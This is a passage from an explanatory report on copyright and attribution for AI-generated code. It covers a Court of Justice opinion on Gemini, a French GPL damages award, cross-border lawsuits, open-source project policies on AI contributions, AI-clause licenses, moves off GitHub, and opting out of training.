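It is also unclear whether a sentence in a code comment is machine-readable. In a photographer's suit against LAION, which assembles datasets for training AI, a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that plain language could be enough. In 2025 the appeals court doubted that software could interpret a reservation of rights written that way in 2021, when LAION collected the pictures. Language models have since weakened that objection. A more established method is robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that crawlers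 should avoid. But an author whose code is on GitHub does not control GitHub's robots.txt, and GitHub does not need a crawler to read files on its own servers.

### The first generative AI case at the EU's top court

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject, *Like Company v. Google*, was brought by a Hungarian publisher that says Google's chatbot Gemini reused its news articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered a non-binding opinion advising the judges how to decide.

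Szpunar considered that the exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He would require developers to respect opt-outs and avoid obviously illegal sources. Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he considers robots.txt a valid way to opt out, and that a website's terms of use might also be valid if current crawlers reliably interpret them. Accepting terms of use as an opt-out would help authors who put a reservation in a header.

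The judges may not settle any of this. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised them to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also warned that some of his views on those questions were provisional.

His advice on answers concerns a chatbot that looks up an article on the web and uses it to respond, which is more like a coding agent opening a file than like Copilot. Szpunar would find copying if the chatbot got around a technical barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reused the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needed the original, though facts themselves are not protected. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the publisher's example probably fails this test. When asked about a singer's plan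 to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, Gemini described a pool and gave its measurements, but the article had never mentioned a pool.

The publisher sued under a special right for the press, which does not protect software. A court could still apply similar reasoning to code. An agent that returns the 40-line converter from an open file has reused the code's form, and the user does not need to visit the repository. Szpunar would hold a provider responsible if such copying was inherent in its business model, or if the provider had not taken adequate measures to prevent it. An author could meet that standard much more easily than the one in *Cox*, which requires a provider to intend its users' infringement. GitHub could cite its duplicate filter as such a measure, though customers can switch it off.

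### A French award for missing GPL notices

European courts have enforced open-source terms against large companies, though in the cases discussed here they have not yet done so for AI output. In 2005 the French telecom company Orange bid for work on a government web portal, which ran from 2009 to 2016. Orange's system included Lasso, a library that handles logins. Its publisher, the small company Entr'ouvert, offered it under the GPL or a paid commercial license (Meeker, 2024, *French Court Issues Damages Award for Violation of GPL*).

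Entr'ouvert began its dispute with Orange in 2011. A Paris court dismissed its copyright claim in 2019 because it treated the breach of the GPL as a contract matter, the same mistake the American trial court made in *Jacobsen*. France's highest court sent the case back, and in February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed the copyright. Orange had left out required notices and offers of source code, and had violated Entr'ouvert's moral rights, according to DLA Piper (2024).

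The table compares the award with what a US author could expect after registering too late for statutory damages.

| Part of the award | Entr'ouvert received | US author who registered late |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | €500,000 | Provable losses, such as unpaid license fees |
| Orange's profits | €150,000 | Profits linked to the copied code |
| Moral damages | €150,000 | None for software |
| Legal costs | €60,000 | Normally none |

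Much of the €860,000 total reflects Entr'ouvert's business model more than the generosity of French law, because a company that sells licenses can show a court what it lost. The author of a free date converter could not expect €500,000 in either country. French law's advantages are moral damages and partial recovery of legal costs without registration, although the €60,000 awarded for them is not much for 13 years of litigation.

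### Suing an American company abroad

An author must first find a court with jurisdiction. If a code generator delivers a copy of the author's function to a programmer in Germany, the author has a good basis for suing there over that copy, but usually not over copies delivered elsewhere. The author can bring a broader claim against a vendor's European subsidiary in the subsidiary's home country, if the subsidiary was responsible for the output. GitHub has an extra defense against authors with GitHub accounts, because its terms of service require disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts. Consumers in the EU may be able to avoid that clause.

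Training in the United States is much harder to challenge in Europe. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) explains that under EU rules, the law of the place where the copying happens governs it, even if the company later offers the model in Europe. A German judge would therefore have to apply American law, including fair use. The Munich court did so in the Suno case and rejected the fair use defense, but its jurisdiction over the American training rested on a special rule for collecting societies, which an individual programmer cannot use.

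The EU's AI Act is also meant to cover models trained abroad. It requires developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) points out that this is in tension with copyright law, which applies country by country. Regulators enforce the Act, so it does not give the date converter's author a claim for damages.

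A court victory abroad may change the tool in only one country. The Munich order against OpenAI, for example, covers storing the disputed song lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Collecting money is easiest if the losing company has assets in Europe. Otherwise the author must ask an American court to recognize the judgment, and California's recognition statute covers money awards but not injunctions.

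The Ninth Circuit has been fairly receptive to requests to enforce foreign judgments. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022), it considered a French award of €2 million against a San Francisco publisher who had reproduced photographs of Picasso's works. The publisher argued that enforcing the award would offend American policy on fair use. The court disagreed because it doubted that the copying was fair use. An AI company would have a better argument if the judgment concerned training that American courts consider fair use, but a weaker one if it concerned verbatim output.

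Costs also deter claimants. In Germany the loser pays a share of the winner's legal fees, set by a statutory scale. A claimant from outside Europe may have to deposit security for those fees before the case goes ahead.

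## How developers and open-source organizations responded

Most open-source authors will never sue over a missing notice, so whether they get credit depends more on what other developers, projects and code hosts do than on lawsuits. A few organizations commented on the Ninth Circuit's ruling within days, but communities had begun making their own rules years earlier. Every practical measure described below predates the ruling.

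### Reactions to the ruling

Mullin, writing for EFF on the day of the decision, called it a "big win" for internet users and programmers. It helps programmers whose code happens to resemble someone else's, whether they wrote it or generated it. But programmers whose own code is reproduced without its notice lost a possible claim, and many people belong to both groups.

Two days later, Lee wrote for CCIA that the court had adopted the trade group's position, which was only partly true. CCIA had filed a joint brief with Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, arguing that section 1202(b) creates no duty to put notices on new works and that training of this kind is fair use. The court agreed on the first point but did not decide the second. Lee did not, however, call the ruling a blanket defense.

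The heads of two open-source organizations stressed how little the court had decided. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) interviewed both for the news site DevOps.com in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*. The headline names the wrong court, and neither sounded as worried as it suggests.

Duane O'Brien, the new executive director of the Open Source Initiative, said the court had answered "a narrow question about one provision of the DMCA" and had not decided whether the companies honored the licenses. He said nearly every open-source license is "unambiguous" about keeping notices and that companies that build AI tools should comply. The licenses are clear about whole copies, but the companies can still dispute how the requirement to keep notices applies to short fragments and to code sent to a customer's editor.

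Karen Sandler, a lawyer who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, warned that "it's very easy to overread this decision." She pointed out that generating code may still infringe copyright, and that the decision depended on whether anyone had removed copyright information. Vaughan-Nichols adds that most of the claims failed on procedural grounds, but this is an overstatement because only the input theory did.

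By 5 December, no statement about the ruling from the programmers' lawyers, GitHub, the Free Software Foundation or the publishers' and authors' groups had been widely reported. Their earlier positions don't reliably show what they think now, because the court decided the case on a different ground from Tigar's. The publishers' groups, for example, had opposed the identicality requirement, but the court did not rely on it in ruling against the programmers.

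### What developers disagree about

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, wrote in January 2026 that he felt great about language models having learned from his code. He saw it as a continuation of his lifelong effort to make code and knowledge available to everyone. He also expected the models to help small teams compete with large companies.

Developers who share this view see learning from other people's code as the purpose of open source. Programmers have always read each other's work and used what they learned without crediting every source. A code generator extends that benefit to people who would never have found or understood the original repository.

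Butterick, the programmer and lawyer who helped bring the *Doe* case, argued the opposite in October 2022, warning that Copilot would cut users off from open-source communities. Someone who finds a library by searching may report a bug, suggest a fix or eventually help maintain it, but a person who gets the same code from Copilot does not learn that the project exists. On this view, authors gave up payment in exchange for credit and a chance of attracting contributors, and a company that sells the code back without their names has broken that bargain.

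The two sides are often talking about different outputs. Sanfilippo's argument is strongest when the generator returns new code, because no common open-source license requires people to give credit for only learning from the code. His argument does little to justify returning 40 lines verbatim without their header. Even if he doesn't mind this happening to his own code, he cannot waive the notice requirement for other people's code.

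Perfect attribution would satisfy the licenses but might not bring back the contributors Butterick says open source is losing. If only about 1% of suggestions match existing code, putting a notice on every match would leave the other 99% unchanged, and those suggestions also give programmers less reason to look for a library. A developer can consistently believe that model makers should be free to train on public code and that they should supply the notice when the output is a copy. The license texts support that position better than either extreme.

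Some developers also disliked the DMCA claim but did not side with the companies. In August 2024, an LWN commenter thought applying section 1202 to AI training was "a real stretch", but considered the license claim central to the case. This is one person's view, and comment threads cannot show how common it is.

Survey data on the dispute are thin. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 65,000 developers in 2024. Of those who answered a question about the ethics of AI, 65% were concerned about missing or incorrect attribution for sources of data. Only misinformation worried more of them, at 79%. Of all respondents, 76% were using AI tools in their work or planned to, and many evidently used them despite the concern about attribution. The ethics question was not specifically about code or licenses, and many respondents had probably never published an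 open-source project. The answers show that missing credit bothers many developers, but not what they think the law should require.

### Project rules on AI-written contributions

Open-source projects accept code from people they may never meet, so they have to decide whether those people may use a generator. Their answers range from a ban to permission with disclosure:

| Project | Date | Position on AI-written code |
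|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a Linux distribution | April 2024 | Forbidden |
| NetBSD, an operating system | May 2024 | Forbidden without written approval from the project's core team |
| QEMU, a hardware emulator | June 2025 | Declined |
| Fedora, a Linux distribution | October 2025 | Allowed, with disclosure of significant use |
| Debian, a Linux distribution | March 2026 | Discussion of a draft policy ended without a vote |
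| Linux kernel | By April 2026 | Allowed, with human responsibility and a disclosure tag |

Gentoo's council cited copyright, quality and ethics as its reasons for restricting AI-generated code. NetBSD presumes that such code is "tainted", its term for code whose license status is in doubt. Both projects had reason to be cautious even if most generated code is not copied, because a volunteer project has little money for a lawsuit, and removing a doubtful function years later, after other code depends on it, can take a lot of work.

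QEMU tied its ban to the existing Developer's Certificate of Origin, in which contributors state that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's license. QEMU's maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly sign it for generated code while the law on such code was unsettled. A contributor who asks a generator for a date converter, for example, might receive a verbatim copy of MIT-licensed code without its license header, believe the code is new, and sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith.

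The Linux kernel uses the same certificate but accepts AI-assisted code. Its documentation forbids AI agents to sign, because only a person can legally make the promise. The person who submits the code must review it, ensure it complies with the kernel's license, and take full responsibility for it. This makes it clear who is to blame for a mistake, but it doesn't help the contributor detect copied code, since a careful reviewer can find every bug in the date converter without discovering who wrote it. QEMU's rule therefore does more to keep out unmarked copies if contributors obey it, though the kernel's rule doesn't tempt honest people to hide their use of a common tool.

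Projects also worry about whether copyright law lets them license generated code at all, a question the chardet rewrite raised too. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), published three weeks before the ruling, explains that only a natural person can be an author, with the United Kingdom and Ireland as partial exceptions. If a generator reproduces the author's 40 lines, the author keeps whatever copyright they had in them, even if the project and the contributor who submitted them have none.

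A ban on generated code helps an author whose notice is missing only within the project that adopted it. It can keep an unmarked copy out of QEMU but has no effect on a company's closed-source product, where the author is also less likely to find the copy. Rejecting generated code also doesn't restore anyone's credit. Public access to these projects' code and history may help the author more. The author can search for a distinctive comment, show the maintainers the original file and ask them to add the header. The maintainers have a strong reason to agree, because they depend on other people respecting the same kinds of licenses.

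### What a disclosure tag records

Fedora and the Linux kernel both use an "Assisted-by" line in commit messages. In the kernel's format, the line names the AI tool and the model version. Fedora requires contributors to disclose when a significant part of a change is unaltered output from an AI tool. Debian's draft would also have required labels for such code.

These tags credit the generator but not the people whose code the model learned from. A tag on the verbatim date converter would not satisfy the MIT License, and a reader could even mistakenly think the model had written the function from scratch.

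But a tag can be good evidence for an author who finds 40 matching lines in another project. It shows which model was involved and when the code arrived, so the author can test the same model with a similar prompt. Without a tag, the author has to work out whether a person copied the file or a generator produced the lines. The difference affects which claim to bring, because a notice-removal claim is more promising against a person or agent that opened the original file than against a model that predicted the code.

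The tags depend on contributors being honest, so a missing tag is only weak evidence that no AI was used. They also work best where the commit history is public. A company that sells a closed-source program can label every AI-written line internally, but a developer whose open-source code was copied into it may never see those labels.

### Licenses with AI clauses

An author who objects to AI training on their code might add a sentence to the license forbidding it. The license would then no longer be open source, because the Open Source Definition does not allow a license to exclude a field of work such as training AI models. Distributions that accept only open-source software would have to leave the project out, and companies that automatically approve the MIT License would have to ask their lawyers about the modified version.

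The clause banning training might also have no effect if training is fair use, because the company would not need the author's permission and copyright law might preempt a contract claim based on the ban. If a court finds that training is not fair use, the ban matters much more, because the company could not then argue that the open-source license permitted the copying.

Another approach is to allow training under certain conditions. Antipov (2026) reported in June, in *Хватит халявы* ("No more freeloading"), that scholars wanted to make AI companies follow open-source rules. Grant Shanklin, Emmie Hine and colleagues had proposed a license along these lines in 2025. Their "contextual copyleft" would extend the duty to share from programs derived from the code to models trained on it, so a company could train on the code only if it made the resulting model open too.

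Such a license is more likely than a ban to count as open source, since it excludes nobody who accepts its terms. It would still need to overcome the objection that a model is not a derivative work of every file in its training data, and like the ban, it can be enforced only where training requires permission. Even if it worked, it would mainly give authors access to the model. They could examine it and test it freely for memorized code, but it could still produce that code without a header, so authors who want credit would also need a term about output.

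Developers who add a ban on AI training to an existing copyleft license may not be able to enforce it. Version 3 of the GPL and its relative the Affero GPL, which also covers software that people use over a network, let recipients remove any "further restriction" that someone has added. Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) explains this power in a dispute about badgeware, software whose added terms prevent users from removing advertising. The same wording would seem to apply to a ban on AI training, so a company could remove the ban and train on the code under the ordinary license.

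That reading may not succeed in court. In a dispute over the database program Neo4j, a federal trial court in California held that a licensee could not remove a restriction that the copyright owner itself had added. Authors who want a ban would do better to write a separate license and not call it the GPL.

A new license also doesn't change the terms of earlier releases. If the date converter's author adopts an AI clause in December 2026, everyone can still take the November version under the MIT License, and the clause won't apply to models that companies have already trained. A project with 200 contributors may need permission from many of them before it can change its terms. The author could avoid most of these problems by instead adding a sentence to the header, stating that they regard AI output containing a substantial portion of the code as a copy that needs the notice. This adds no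 restriction to the MIT License, so it doesn't threaten the license's open-source status. A court would not have to accept the author's reading, but a company that had seen the sentence could hardly claim that nobody had raised the issue.

### Leaving GitHub

The Software Freedom Conservancy began a campaign called Give Up GitHub in June 2022, partly because of Copilot. It stopped using GitHub for its own projects and said it would accept new member projects only if they had a long-term plan to leave GitHub.

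Two better-known moves came later, mainly for reasons other than missing credit. The Zig programming language moved to Codeberg, a nonprofit host based in Germany, in November 2025. Its founder, Andrew Kelley, complained about neglected faults in GitHub's automation service and about GitHub pushing Copilot on a project that bans AI contributions. Gentoo, which had also objected to GitHub's attempts to promote Copilot in its repositories, began accepting contributions through Codeberg in February 2026.

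Codeberg's members then voted on AI. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reported in July that they adopted a statement that Codeberg does not and will not use its projects' code or data to train generative AI. They also voted by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to change the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, a common term for software built by prompting an AI and accepting what it writes. Around half of the active members voted, so about a third of the active membership supported the change. The result shows what committed members of one host wanted, which may differ from what developers in general want.

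Codeberg's promise about training binds only Codeberg. Anyone may still copy an open-source project from its servers and train on it elsewhere, on the same terms as before. Technical barriers have had limited success. In 2025 Codeberg found that some AI crawlers could get past Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before loading a page. The ban on vibe-coded projects may keep some unmarked copies off the site, but a project written mostly by hand could still contain one, such as a generated date converter.

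Moving a project off GitHub has a legal advantage for authors with GitHub accounts. Under GitHub's terms, the permission they give the company ends when they remove their content, unless other users have forked it (made linked copies on the site). An author who deletes an unforked project can therefore argue that GitHub may no longer rely on those terms for new training and must follow the open-source license. But popular projects nearly always have forks, and a project that keeps a mirror on GitHub has not removed its content.

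Deleting the repository could also make it harder for the author to get credit, because code referencing searches only GitHub's collection. If the only copy of the date converter moves to Codeberg, a model that has already memorized it can still produce it, but GitHub may no longer recognize the match or link to the author. Authors who care most about credit may be better off leaving a public copy on GitHub with its header intact, even if they work elsewhere, while those who care more about withholding permission have a reason to remove it.

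### Opting out of training

GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train its models on data from people's use of Copilot unless they opted out. The change took effect on 24 April for the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and did not apply to Business or Enterprise customers. The data include what users type, the suggestions they accept and the code around the cursor.

The setting applies only to a user's own Copilot sessions. Switching it off does not withdraw a public repository from training, so the date converter's author could still find the published file in a training set. If another programmer opens a copy of the converter while using Copilot with the setting on, GitHub may collect those lines from that session. The author will not know and cannot opt out on the other programmer's behalf.

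BigCode, the research project behind The Stack, built a search page where developers could check whether the dataset included their GitHub repositories and ask for them to be removed from later versions. The Stack's terms require users to update to those versions so that they stop using the removed code. However, someone who downloaded an old version can ignore this requirement, and a model already trained on that version retains any code it memorized.

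Removal also applies only to the author's own repository, not to copies of the code in other projects. If 300 other projects contain the date converter, those 300 copies remain, and some have probably lost the header. The model then has nearly as many chances to memorize the function, but the copy most likely to identify the author is gone. Removal is more effective for code that exists in only one place, because removing the file before training prevents the model from memorizing it from that dataset, which no notice or disclosure tag can do.
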